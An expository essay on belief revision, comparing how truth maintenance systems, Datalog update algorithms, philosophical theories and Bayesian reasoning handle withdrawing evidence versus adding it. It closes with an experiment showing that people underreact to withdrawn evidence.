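To check whether the repair can start, the program looks in that claim's label for a set whose members are all current assumptions. When M, R and K are all assumed, it finds two. If the courier withdraws the message, R and K remain, so {R, K} still qualifies. If the storekeeper then withdraws the receipt, only K is left and neither set qualifies. During both withdrawals, the program changes no marks and searches for no alternatives. If the courier reinstates the message, M rejoins the current assumptions.

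The work happens earlier, when the program adds a justification. It takes one set from the label of each statement the conclusion depends on, in every combination, and merges them. In de Kleer's example, one statement has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D} and another has {A, C}, {D, E}. A conclusion that needs both gets four candidates:

- {A, B, C}, which stays;
- {A, B, D, E}, which goes because the program already knows that A, B and E contradict one another;
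- {A, B, C, D}, which goes because it contains {A, B, C};
- {B, C, D, E}, which stays.

De Kleer says that adding a justification is the only basic operation that can take much processing. His system thus reverses the usual pattern, so that additions take a lot of processing and withdrawals take little.

Additions can require a great deal of computation, because n assumptions form 2ⁿ possible sets. De Kleer considers the method practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because real problems seldom require the program to examine more than a small fraction of the sets. But labels can grow quickly. If a job needs ten parts, and each part has two independent documents, either of which is enough to show that it arrived, then the belief that all ten arrived has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal support sets.

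Withdrawal also takes little computation only for things the designer has marked as assumptions. De Kleer calls deleting a justification "inherently inefficient for all TMSs" (truth maintenance systems), because the program has to recompute every label that depends on it. If the justification helped to establish a contradiction, the program must also restore sets that it discarded as contradictory, which could affect any label. His remedy is to attach an extra assumption to every justification that might need to be withdrawn, which requires the designer to foresee which ones those are. For example, the rule that a courier's message means delivery would carry its own assumption, and the program would retract the rule by declaring that assumption contradictory.

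The two designs give the same answers when no defaults or contradictions are involved. In *AutoResearch*, Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) ran a Doyle-style and a de Kleer-style program on 3,600 revisions to synthetic research records. Both programs gave the correct result every time.

### Circular support

A count needs much less storage than a label. The counting algorithm of Gupta and colleagues stores only the number of ways to derive each conclusion. Their example is a network with one-way links from a to b, b to c, b to e, a to d and d to c. The program lists each pair of points connected by a path of two links. There are two such paths from a to c, through b and through d, and one from a to e. Deleting the link from a to b lowers both counts by one. The program keeps (a, c), whose count is now one, and removes (a, e), whose count is now zero. It changes only the pairs it must, and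 keeping the counts adds little or no computation to deriving the pairs.

Counting fails when conclusions support each other. Suppose the manager has the courier's message but no receipt. From the part's arrival, she infers that accounts has booked the supplier's invoice, which she has never seen. She also has a rule that accounts books invoices only for goods that have arrived, so a booked invoice is a reason to believe the part arrived.

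The arrival now has a count of two, one for the message and one for the invoice, and the invoice has a count of one. When the courier withdraws the message, the arrival's count falls to one. It never reaches zero, because the arrival and the invoice still support each other. The program keeps both conclusions without any evidence for either, which is inertia in the sense of the first section.

Counting complete chains of reasoning back to the premises does not help. The message supports the arrival, which supports the invoice, which supports the arrival again, so the number of chains is infinite. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend counting only when the rules are not recursive, meaning that no conclusion can contribute to its own derivation.

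Doyle's system avoids the problem by requiring a chain of support that does not loop. In de Kleer's system, the arrival has the label {M}, the invoice inherits {M}, and the rule from the invoice back to the arrival adds {M} again, which leaves the arrival's label unchanged. Once M is withdrawn, neither label contains a set of premises that all still hold.

### Delete and rederive

For recursive rules, Gupta and colleagues propose delete-and-rederive (DRed), an algorithm that needs no labels or counts. It first deletes everything that might depend on the withdrawn premise, then restores whatever has another derivation. The example below puts the receipt back and keeps the two invoice rules. When the courier withdraws the message, the algorithm runs as follows.

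| Phase | What the program does | Conclusions it holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Arrival, invoice, repair |
| Overdelete | Removes the message, the arrival that follows from it, and the invoice and repair that follow from the arrival | None |
| Rederive | Checks each deleted conclusion against what is left, and finds that the receipt supports the arrival | Arrival |
| Insert | Derives the consequences of the restored arrival | Arrival, invoice, repair |

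The loop causes no error because the program has already deleted the invoice when it checks the arrival. Without the receipt, the second phase would find nothing to restore, and all three conclusions would correctly stay deleted.

Adding the message to a database that already contains the receipt takes less work than withdrawing it. The standard method for insertions applies only rules that have at least one new fact to work on. Here it applies one rule, obtains "the part arrived", finds that conclusion already stored and stops. To withdraw the message, the program deletes three conclusions and then restores all three.

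An insertion can stop at the first conclusion the program already holds. DRed cannot stop a deletion there, because that conclusion may depend entirely on the premise being withdrawn.

The gap widens over a series of changes. Suppose ten documents each show that a part arrived, and the arrival starts a chain of 100 further conclusions, each derived from the one before. Adding the documents one at a time takes 110 rule applications, ten for the documents and 100 for the chain. If the documents are then withdrawn one at a time, DRed deletes the conclusion that the part arrived and the whole chain at each withdrawal, and restores them after each of the first nine. It performs 1,010 deletions and 909 restorations in total, though only the last 101 deletions are necessary.

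A better record removes most of this waste. *Modular Materialisation of Datalog Programs* (2018) describes a variant of DRed that counts only the derivations of each conclusion by non-recursive rules, so the count for the arrival includes the documents but not the invoice. Overdeletion stops at any conclusion whose count is above zero. In the series above, each of the first nine withdrawals lowers one count, and only the tenth deletes anything. If the count reaches zero, the program deletes and rederives as DRed does, so loops still cause no errors.

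Another method, the Backward/Forward algorithm, looks for alternative derivations before it deletes a conclusion. In the shipment case, it would find the receipt first and so would not delete the arrival. According to *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, the algorithm often outperforms DRed in practice, but not always.

### How much more a deletion can cost

*A Differential Datalog Interpreter* reports that the work DRed does grows with the amount of data at the same rate as deriving everything from scratch. For some rules, it grows faster. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* gives an example in which deriving the conclusions takes time proportional to n, but rederivation after a deletion takes time proportional to n².

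Suppose there are n crates, each containing the same standard packing slip and one part found in no other crate, and a rule says that any two items in the same crate travelled together. The program can derive all the pairs in one pass through the crates. If someone then deletes all the parts from the records, the program deletes every pair that includes a part and checks whether each pair can be derived another way. For the slip and part 7, it must find out whether any crate still contains both. If it looks up the slip first, it gets all n crates and has to check each for part 7. Doing this for all n pairs takes n² checks.

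Looking up the part first would be quick, since no crate contains it any more. But the program also stored each pair in the opposite order, so if it always takes each pair's items in their stored order, half of its searches start with the slip. With 1,000 crates it makes about a million checks, whereas recomputation would have needed only one pass through the 1,000 slips.

The extra computation comes from running a rule backwards, from a conclusion to its possible grounds. Hybrid algorithms that store separate counts for recursive and non-recursive derivations do not need that step. In the same paper's experiments, they were usually significantly faster than the older methods, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and maintaining the counts added almost no overhead.

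All of these methods take polynomial time. For a fixed set of Datalog rules, recomputation time grows at most as some power of the number of facts, so finding which conclusions still hold after a premise is withdrawn is never intractable in the sense of the next results.

### Choosing what to delete

Choosing which source facts to delete so that a given result disappears is a different problem, and it is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2002), in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, consider two goals for this problem, losing as few other results as possible and deleting as few source facts as possible.

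One of their examples has a table of the groups each user belongs to and a table of the files each group can read. A query combines them to list which files each user can read. To stop a user from reading a file, an administrator must go through every group that connects them and either remove the user from the group or remove the group's access to the file. With k shared groups there are 2ᵏ ways to do this, and each may also stop the user from reading other files or stop other users from reading this one.

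The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into such a case. Each shared group stands for a variable, which is true if the administrator removes the user from the group and false if she removes the file. A colleague who belongs to groups 1, 2 and 3 must keep access to the file, so the file must stay in at least one of those groups, and at least one of the three variables must be true. The original user must still be able to read a second file, so the user must stay in at least one of that file's groups, and at least one of those groups' variables must be false. The administrator can avoid all side effects exactly when every such condition can hold at once, and deciding whether they can is a known NP-hard problem.

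The difficulty depends on which operations the query uses. Buneman and colleagues distinguish four: selecting rows, projecting (keeping only some columns), joining tables and taking unions. Both goals are NP-hard for queries that combine a join with a projection or a union. They take polynomial time for queries that use only selection, projection and union, or only selection and join.

Deciding whether a deletion without side effects exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method can guarantee to come within any fixed factor of the fewest lost results. Finding the fewest source facts to delete can be approximated, but it is as hard to approximate as the set cover problem. For set cover, a simple greedy method comes within a logarithmic factor of the best answer, and under a standard assumption no efficient method does substantially better.

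These results do not apply to many practical queries. Buneman and colleagues note that the question about side effects is tractable for joins on keys, the columns that uniquely identify each row. *Annotation propagation revisited for key preserving views* proposes a condition on keys for the same purpose.

The theorem covers giving up a conclusion, where AGM contraction also leaves a choice of what to remove, but not withdrawing a premise. If the administrator has already decided which memberships to delete, the program only has to rerun the query, which takes polynomial time. Even giving up a conclusion is hard only when the program must remove no more than necessary, since taking the user out of every group would always work.

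The computational difficulty of AGM revision is limited evidence for the asymmetry, because a reasoner that only ever adds premises faces the same difficulty whenever it has to work out what follows from them. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as generally co-NP-complete, and computer scientists believe that co-NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithms. Working out whether a sentence follows from a set of premises in propositional logic is also co-NP-complete.

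### When additions are expensive too

With defaults, adding a premise can remove conclusions, so the program may have to do the same work for an insertion as for a deletion. Suppose a workshop's rule is to order a replacement if it needs a part and nothing shows that the part arrived. From the replacement, the program derives a purchase order and a budget entry. When the courier's message comes in, the program derives the arrival and must then remove all three conclusions, except any it can derive another way. DRed does this by overdeleting and rederiving, as it would for a withdrawal. If the courier later withdraws the message and there is no receipt, the program adds the three conclusions again.

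Datalog systems usually keep such rules in layers. The program determines everything that has arrived before it applies any rule that depends on something not having arrived. This guarantees a single result, so although the insertion takes more work, the program doesn't have to choose between possible results.

Doyle's system does not require layers, so its justifications can form loops. One justification might have the program use the north bench unless it uses the south bench, and another might have it use the south bench unless it uses the north. The nodes can then be marked legally in two ways. If a justification has the program accept a statement unless it accepts that same statement, no legal marking exists. Adding one justification can create such a loop, and de Kleer notes that loops with an odd number of "unless" steps can make the program run forever and take a lot of computation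 to detect.

After a user adds or deletes a justification, several markings may be legal. Doyle wants the program to choose one that differs as little as possible from the previous marking. Finding one quickly is difficult, so his system only approximates this goal.

### Errors in the record

Every fast method of withdrawal depends on records that the program made earlier, and keeping those records takes time and memory. Gärdenfors objected to recording reasons partly because of the resources it requires. Doyle replied that ranking beliefs by entrenchment requires no less. If the ranking contains enough information to recover the reasons, updating it takes at least as much work as updating the reasons themselves.

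A faulty record also leads to wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues tested this on synthetic research projects in which claims rest on experiments and a manuscript rests on the claims. They damaged the record in different ways, withdrew some of the evidence and measured how many statements stayed in the manuscript after losing their support.

Dropping 5% of the true links between evidence and claims left 17.2% of the unsupported statements in place. If a claim needs two experiments and the record mentions only one, the program won't remove the claim when the other is withdrawn. Adding 10% false links left 23.4% of the unsupported statements in place, and adding 30% left 61.2%, even though no true link was missing, because the program can treat a false link as an alternative support set. Recording "needs both experiments" as "either experiment is enough" throughout left 57.1% in place.

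A program that records only which claims are downstream of which, without their support sets, makes the opposite error, over-retraction. A program that flagged everything downstream of the withdrawn evidence caught every claim that had lost its support, but it also flagged 30.3% of the claims that another support set still justified.

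## Epistemology: whether a believer must remember its reasons

The programs in the previous section can withdraw a premise quickly because they record what each conclusion depends on. People remember far less about the reasons for their beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether they ought to remember more.

On the foundations theory of belief change, a person should hold a belief if and only if she has a satisfactory reason for it. Her reasons must lead back, without circles, to beliefs that need no further support. On the coherence theory, she may keep a belief as long as it fits with her other beliefs, whatever its origin. When she has to change her mind, she should change as little as possible. Doyle gives AGM as an example of the coherence theory, while its defenders use his truth maintenance system as their main example of the foundations theory.

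The two theories differ most sharply over what to do when a belief loses its support. The foundations theory applies the same standard to adopting a belief and keeping it, so a believer must drop a belief that has lost its last reason. Under the coherence theory, a believer can keep a belief without a reason, so losing one does not by itself require dropping the belief.

### Harman's argument from memory

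The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986). He contrasts two principles about when to give up a belief P:

- Negative undermining: stop believing P whenever you do not associate it with an adequate justification.
- Positive undermining: stop believing P whenever you positively believe that your reasons for it are no good.

The foundations theory implies negative undermining, which Harman rejects in favour of positive undermining. As Feldman (1989) summarises the argument in a review of Harman's book, negative undermining requires people to keep track of their justifications. They generally can't, and they shouldn't try, because they would fill their minds with information they don't need. The foundations theory therefore implies that they should abandon most of their beliefs, which is implausible.

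Suppose the manager still believes in December that the spare part arrived in March, but has forgotten the courier's message, which was her only evidence. Negative undermining requires her to drop the belief, but positive undermining lets her keep it because she does not think her reasons were bad.

The courier then admits that its March messages were worthless. If she still remembered that her belief rested on the message, both principles would require her to give up the belief. Since she has forgotten, the admission makes no difference under either principle. She should already have dropped the belief under negative undermining when she forgot the message, and she may keep it under positive undermining because she doesn't connect the admission with the belief.

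Psychologists have found that people often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that these are cases of positive undermining, and that keeping the belief is therefore irrational even on Harman's coherence theory, which seems to allow it.

That seems right for a belief that the person still connects with the discredited evidence, but less so for beliefs derived from that one. Suppose the manager had concluded from the arrival that the supplier was reliable, and then forgot why she thought so. If she does remember the message when the courier makes its admission, she gives up her belief in the arrival but keeps her good opinion of the supplier. Positive undermining affects only the beliefs whose connections she remembers, whereas Doyle's program would follow all the connections.

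### Other reasons for a forgotten belief

Harman's argument assumes that someone who has lost her original justification for a belief has no justification for it. Feldman disagrees. He no longer knew why he had first believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was generally right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him recently. Those facts justified the belief when he was writing. He thinks he would not be justified in believing that next Sunday would be sunny if he had no forecast and no such background knowledge, even if nothing counted against the belief.

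David Christensen makes a similar point with two cases discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*. In one, he believes that India has more people than the United States but has forgotten his source. In the other, he flips a coin and decides, without looking, to believe that it landed tails. He can't cite evidence in either case, yet only the belief about India is reasonable. Christensen explains the difference by his background beliefs about India, for instance that his source was reliable and that nobody has ever contradicted him. Hamid Vahid objects that the cases are not parallel, because Christensen never had any evidence about the coin to forget, while in the India case he has forgotten only who told him.

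Vahid's objection weakens the comparison but supports Feldman's point. If the believer in the India case still has enough information to justify the belief, then people often still have reasons for a belief after forgetting its source, and the foundations theory does not require them to give up most of what they believe.

However, a general reason like this is a poor guide to which beliefs to doubt when support is withdrawn. "I am usually right about deliveries" supports all the manager's beliefs about deliveries. When the courier makes its admission, she can either doubt all her beliefs about March deliveries a little, including those she once had a signed receipt for, or doubt none of them. To tell which ones the admission affects, she would need to remember her original evidence.

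Sakuragi's *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* examines a related pair of cases from Alvin Goldman. Two people hold the same belief from memory. One formed it on good evidence and the other on bad, and both have irreversibly forgotten that evidence. The cases are difficult for any theory on which justification depends only on a person's present state. Vahid suggests that a belief can remain justified if it was originally well grounded and nothing now defeats it, even if the believer can't show this. This distinguishes the two people, but it doesn't help either of them decide what to believe, because neither can check how their belief was formed.

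### The cost of keeping track

Harman's principle of clutter avoidance is that people should not fill their minds with trivialities. He says the foundations theory would have them store "an incredible number of mostly perceptual original premises", along with many intermediate steps. *Forget and Forgive* (2015) agrees that rationality cannot require anyone to keep track of the large amount of evidence they receive every day.

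The principle also counts against part of the coherence theory. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) notes that Harman uses it to argue that people need not believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs. An AGM belief set contains all these consequences, so the objection applies unless the set represents what a person is committed to believing, as Levi proposes, rather than what she has in mind.

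Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, questions whether the coherence theory is less demanding for the believer. He distinguishes tasks that are hard in practice, which a bigger computer could do, from tasks that are hard in principle, which a bigger computer wouldn't help with. Keeping track of reasons is hard only in practice, since programs like Doyle's can do it.

Measuring coherence may be hard in principle. Harman never defines coherence exactly, but he describes a network of beliefs that support and explain one another. Suppose each link in the network has some chance of failing. To find how well one belief supports another, a reasoner has to combine all the paths between them, including paths that share links. This is the network reliability problem, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

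Millgram's argument depends on his guess about what coherence involves, and he concedes that good approximations might exist. The argument also applies only to the part of Harman's theory that compares whole systems of belief. The rule that matters most for lost evidence is to keep a belief until something counts against it, and following this rule requires almost no computation.

### Gärdenfors's case against records

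In *The dynamics of belief systems*, which first appeared in 1990, Gärdenfors used Harman's distinction to argue for AGM. Doyle quotes his claim that keeping track of the sources of beliefs is "intellectually extremely costly" and that this burden far outweighs the benefits, because people do not often withdraw a justification. Whether the record is worth keeping therefore depends on how often support disappears and how much harm an outdated belief does.

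Gärdenfors also argues that a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment already contains information about reasons. Suppose someone believes that it is raining (r) and that Oscar is wearing his hat (h), and then gives up r. Whether she keeps h depends on which of two sentences ranks higher:

- "r or h", which amounts to "if it isn't raining, Oscar is still wearing his hat";
- "r or not h", which amounts to "if Oscar is wearing his hat, it is raining".

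If the first ranks higher, she keeps h. If the second ranks higher, she gives up h along with r, as she should if rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat.

Gärdenfors considers a general definition like this, due to Wolfgang Spohn, in which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second as well. Doyle points out that the definition fails when a belief has several independent reasons. In the workshop example, the message and the receipt each support the belief in the arrival, so giving up either one leaves that belief in place. The definition therefore counts neither as a reason for it.

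When the courier withdraws the message, the ranking can still give the right result, which is to keep the belief in the arrival. But the receipt is now the only evidence for that belief, so the ranking has to change so that the belief will be given up if the receipt is. Doyle notes that AGM does not specify how rankings change.

### Doyle's reply

Doyle argues that the two approaches differ less than their defenders suppose. Both sides appeal to "conservatism", but they mean different things by it. Gärdenfors means that a reasoner should change no more than it has to, and Doyle's program also tries to change as few beliefs as possible. Harman means that beliefs persist unless there is a reason against them. Doyle can reproduce this by giving each belief P an extra justification when the program first accepts it:

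(∅, {P has been directly challenged}, P).

In the notation of the previous section, this means the program accepts P unless it accepts that someone has directly challenged P. Doyle adds that a reasoner that records its reasons need not use them every time. One of his later systems revises beliefs from its records only when that is convenient.

The extra justification shows that one program can implement either theory, but the theories still differ on what to believe. Suppose the courier and the storekeeper both take back their documents. If the arrival has the extra justification, the program continues to accept it, because nobody has challenged it directly. Without that justification, the program would give it up. The designer has to decide whether losing all the original evidence counts as a challenge, which is the question on which Harman and the foundations theory differ.

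*Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) questions whether AGM is a coherence theory. It proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing beliefs as a logically closed set, and traces the problem to ignoring the difference between derived and non-derived beliefs.

### Pollock's criticism of AGM

In AGM, a reasoner revises its beliefs by adding a sentence. Pollock and Gillies object, from the standpoint of defeasible reasoning, that a person can't simply add a sentence to her justified beliefs, because she needs some perception and some argument to support it. Different arguments for the same sentence also affect her other beliefs differently. They therefore propose that revision add a whole argument to a network of all the reasoner's other arguments, with their strengths and the defeaters between them.

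The network has to keep defeated arguments because their conclusions might be reinstated and because they can still defeat other arguments. In one of their examples, Smith and Jones are equally reliable, and each accuses the other of lying. The listener should not believe either accusation. If Smith then tells her that it is raining, she shouldn't believe that either, because of Jones's accusation. A list of her beliefs would not explain why, since the accusation isn't on it.

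The criticism is most damaging to AGM's rule that a reasoner can keep all its old beliefs when it adds a new sentence consistent with them. Suppose the message is the manager's only evidence, and she has never thought about when the courier's system sends messages. She then learns that it sends them automatically at departure. This is consistent with everything she believes, so under AGM she keeps her belief that the part arrived, although she no longer has a good reason for it.

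A defender of AGM could redescribe the news, as in the first section, so that it contradicts an implicit premise that the messages go out on delivery. But the defender then has to attribute a belief to her in advance for every way one of her inferences might fail.

Pollock and Gillies also reject the Levi identity, which builds revision from a contraction and an expansion. A new argument may undercut beliefs that are consistent with it, so removing only what contradicts it isn't enough.

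Their own definition of contraction is less convincing. To give up P, a reasoner removes every argument for P from the network. This has a single result and needs no ranking. But they define an argument to include the perceptions it starts from. Taken literally, the definition requires the manager to delete the message and the receipt when she gives up her belief in the arrival. She would then also lose anything else she had inferred from them, such as her belief that the storekeeper was at work that day.

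### Adding and removing evidence in odds

The theories discussed so far mostly treat belief as all or nothing. Bayesian theory gives each statement a probability, and in its simplest case, removing evidence exactly reverses the effect of adding it.

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio of E is P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule then says

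new odds on H = old odds on H × likelihood ratio of E.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The table starts from even odds and adds independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Supporting items | Odds | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3:1 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9:1 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 27:1 | 3.30 | 0.96 |

Dropping one of the two items of evidence takes the odds from 9:1 back to 3:1. Keeping both and adding a third with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 has the same effect. Either way, the log-odds fall by 1.10.

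The steps are unequal in probability terms. Starting from 0.90, adding a third supporting item raises the probability by 6 percentage points, while removing one of the original two lowers it by 15. An experimenter who compared these changes would find an asymmetry even if the reasoner treated adding and removing support symmetrically. A fair test either compares removing a supporting item with adding an opposing item of equal strength, from the same starting point, or measures changes in log-odds.

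The symmetry also requires the items to be independent of each other, both if H is true and if it is false. Suppose the second document is a photocopy of the first. The two together give odds of 3:1, and so does either one alone. Adding the first document tripled the odds, but dropping it while keeping the photocopy leaves them unchanged. In general, a reasoner removes an item by dividing the odds by the item's likelihood ratio *given the evidence that remains*, which may differ from its ratio when it was added.

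Finally, the withdrawal must not itself be evidence. If the courier takes back messages mainly when it has lost the parcel, the manager should lower her odds by more than the message had raised them.

### Evidence with probability 1

The usual Bayesian rule for learning is conditioning. When a reasoner learns E, its new probability for H is its old P(H | E), and its new probability for E is 1. Conditioning can never lower the probability of E again, because P(E | F) is still 1 whatever F the reasoner learns next. The reasoner can't condition on "not E" either, because "not E" now has probability 0 and the calculation would divide by zero.

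The reasoner also cannot recover its old probability for H from the new one. A probability of 0.75 could result from a prior probability of 0.50 and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, or from a prior probability of 0.75 and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, which gives H no support. Withdrawing the evidence should give 0.50 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

One solution is for the reasoner to keep its initial probabilities and a separate list of evidence. Its probability for H is always its initial probability for H given everything on the list. To withdraw E, it crosses E off the list and recalculates. This is the probabilistic version of recomputation, and it requires the reasoner to remember its evidence. Under this rule, forgetting an item has the same effect as withdrawing it.

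Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that a common view of evidence treats forgotten or degraded evidence wrongly. In one of his cases, which he admits is far-fetched, you build a perfect duplicate of yourself, with all your apparent memories. On the common view, nothing available to you afterwards indicates whether you are the original, so your confidence that you once went to school should fall to about one half. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident, because you knew beforehand that you would have a duplicate and never took that as a reason to doubt your past.

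He supports this with two bets. On Monday, before the duplication, you pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. On Saturday, now undecided, you sell it back for $0.60. Each deal looks good when you make it, but together they guarantee you a loss of $0.30. This argument supports keeping a belief whose evidence has faded, as Harman also recommends. It does not apply to someone who learns that the evidence was worthless, because she has new, relevant information.

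A second solution, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, avoids making evidence certain. If experience changes the probability of E to q, then

new P(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q).

Suppose P(E) starts at 0.5, P(H | E) is 0.75 and P(H | not E) is 0.25, so P(H) is also 0.5. Raising P(E) to 0.9 raises P(H) to 0.70, and lowering P(E) back to 0.5 returns P(H) to 0.5. The reasoner can reverse the change, but only if it remembers that P(E) started at 0.5.

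Harman objected that Jeffrey's rule is unmanageable, because with n pieces of possible evidence a reasoner may need probabilities for 2ⁿ combinations. Millgram replies that most beliefs affect one another only through a few others. For example, his beliefs about the corner grocery affect his beliefs about East Asian politics only through his belief about whether the newspaper he buys there is genuine. Bayesian networks use this fact by storing only direct dependencies. If the network is a tree, an update takes time proportional to the length of the tree's longest path.

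A third solution resembles AGM's Harper identity, under which a reasoner that gives up E keeps the beliefs it would still hold if it came to accept "not E". The probabilistic version averages the reasoner's current probabilities with those it would have if E were false. In the example above, H has probability 0.75 once E is certain and would have 0.25 if E were false, so an equal mixture gives 0.5. But the reasoner has to choose the weights, and it needs probabilities for the case in which E is false, which conditioning did not preserve.

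### The content and weight of a belief

Even a reasoner that avoids certainty needs more than a probability to work out the effect of withdrawing evidence. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1) / (n + 2). This probability is 0.50 both after 1 head in 2 tosses (2/4) and after 20 heads in 40 tosses (21/42). The table shows the effect of one further change in each case.

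| Record | Now | Delete a head | Add a tail | Add a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 heads in 40 tosses | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The probability can be called the content of the belief, and the amount of evidence behind it the belief's weight. The two beliefs have the same content, but the one based on 40 tosses has more weight, so deleting a head hardly changes its probability. A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is therefore right for someone who has seen 40 tosses, but it would show inertia in someone who has seen only two, because the change would be too small.

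In the short record, deleting a head also has a larger effect than adding a tail, unlike in the earlier example with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3. The odds on heads are (k + 1) to (n − k + 1), or 2:2 after one head in two tosses. Deleting the head makes them 1:2, while adding a tail makes them 2:3. Deletion still reverses addition, because putting the head back restores 2:2. But adding a tail does not cancel a head here, because the tail also adds to the weight of the belief.

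The believer does not have to remember each toss. If she keeps k and n, and learns whether the withdrawn toss was a head or a tail, she can calculate the new probability exactly. If she keeps only the probability 0.50, she can't tell whether to change it to 0.33 or 0.49.

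## Experiments on people: withdrawn evidence compared with new evidence

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people often keep believing something after the evidence for it has been withdrawn. This alone does not show that removing support is harder than adding it, because people also misjudge new evidence. Someone who adjusts a belief too little after a withdrawal might underreact to any evidence. Gonçalves and colleagues therefore designed an experiment with coloured balls that compares withdrawals with new evidence of equal strength.

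### Draws and withdrawals of equal strength

At the start of a round, a computer chooses a "truth ball", which is yellow or blue with equal probability, and puts it in a box with two yellow and two blue "noise balls". The participant has to estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow. In each of the first two periods, the computer draws a ball, shows its colour and puts it back, without revealing whether it was the truth ball.

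In each of the next two periods, the participant gets either another draw or a check on an earlier one, with equal probability. For a check, the computer picks one of the earlier draws at random and reveals whether it was the truth ball or a noise ball. If it was the truth ball, the participant knows the answer and the round ends. If it was a noise ball, the evidence from that draw is withdrawn. This resembles an undercutting defeater, because the participant did see, for example, a blue ball, but now knows that its colour is not evidence about the truth ball.

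Participants played 32 rounds and gave an estimate after every period. A more accurate estimate gave them a better chance of receiving the higher of two payments.

If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow, and if it is blue, two are. A yellow draw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3/2 in favour of yellow. A blue draw has a ratio of 2/3, so it exactly cancels a yellow draw.

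If a check shows that a blue draw was noise, withdrawing that draw supports yellow as strongly as a new yellow draw would. When the truth ball is yellow, every blue ball in the box is noise, but when it is blue, only two of the three blue balls are. The check is therefore 1 ÷ (2/3) = 3/2 times as likely to show that a blue draw was noise if the truth ball is yellow, the same ratio as for a new yellow draw.

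| What the participant has seen | Odds on yellow | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3:2 | 60% |
| Yellow, blue | 1:1 | 50% |
| Yellow, blue, news that the blue ball was noise | 3:2 | 60% |
| Yellow, blue, yellow | 3:2 | 60% |

Gonçalves and colleagues compared people's estimates after a draw was withdrawn with estimates from people who had never seen that draw, and also with estimates after an equivalent new draw. They needed both comparisons because either one alone would be ambiguous. If estimates after a withdrawal still differ from those of people who never saw the draw, people may simply be slow to respond to any late information. If people adjust their estimates less after a withdrawal than after a new draw, they may be overreacting to new draws.

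### About half the effect of new evidence

The main version of the experiment had 366 participants, 211 recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2020 and 155 through Prolific in 2024. Including the variants, 1,212 people took part.

On a log-odds scale where a correct response to a draw is 1, participants' beliefs moved by 1.08 on average after a new draw. After a withdrawal, they moved by 0.60 less than after an equivalent new draw, or about 55% less. The gap was almost the same, 0.59, in a comparison with people who had never seen the withdrawn draw. At these average rates, someone whose belief should rise from 50% to 60% would reach about 61% after a new draw but only about 55% after a withdrawal.

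The results in percentage points are similar. A new draw moved estimates by 7.4 points on average, and a withdrawal moved them 3.7 points less. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning versus Unlearning*, put the shortfall at about one third, but the published figure is about half. The Mechanical Turk and Prolific samples gave very similar estimates, and about 70% of individual participants showed the shortfall.

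Withdrawing evidence can strengthen a belief as well as weaken it, so these results don't necessarily show that people cling to what they believe. Someone who thinks the truth ball is probably yellow should become more confident when she learns that a blue draw was noise. The table gives the paper's regression estimates of how strongly participants responded in each case, where 1 is the correct response.

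| | New draw | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Counts against the current belief | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Supports the current belief | 1.56 | 0.24 |

Participants showed confirmation bias with new draws, responding more strongly to those that supported what they already believed, but they responded least to withdrawals that supported it. A reluctance to give up beliefs can't explain this. Participants made too little use of the news that a draw was noise, whichever belief that news favoured.

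### Why a withdrawal is harder to use

Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the shortfall to complexity. The colour of a draw is direct evidence about the truth ball, but the fact that a draw was noise is only indirect evidence. That fact gives participants a reason to favour either colour only when they combine it with the colour of the draw, which always takes an extra step of reasoning.

They looked for signs of this difficulty in three measures:

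- **Accuracy.** The average error was 2.8 percentage points larger after a withdrawal than when participants had never seen the draw, and 1.1 points larger than after an equivalent new draw.
- **Time.** Participants took 6% to 10% longer to respond to a withdrawal, depending on the comparison. The mean response time was 8.8 seconds.
- **Variability.** When the same participant faced equivalent evidence several times, her estimates varied more if the evidence included a withdrawal. The variance was more than a third higher.

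When the withdrawal concerned the latest draw, the shortfall relative to an equivalent new draw fell to 35–40%, and participants answered faster and more consistently. Such a withdrawal is easier to process because the participant can go back to her previous estimate. If an earlier draw turns out to be noise, she has to work out what she would have thought after a set of draws that she never saw on its own. After any withdrawal, participants responded less to the next new draw.

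Participants seemed to notice little of this. In the version that asked how certain they were of each estimate, a withdrawal lowered their confidence by only about two points out of 100.

General biases can't explain the shortfall. Suppose a participant distorts every probability in the same way, saying 57% whenever the correct answer is 60%. A withdrawal and an equivalent new draw lead to the same correct answer, so she would say 57% after either. Gonçalves and colleagues prove that the same holds for any distortion of this kind, and conclude that people must treat withdrawals differently from draws.

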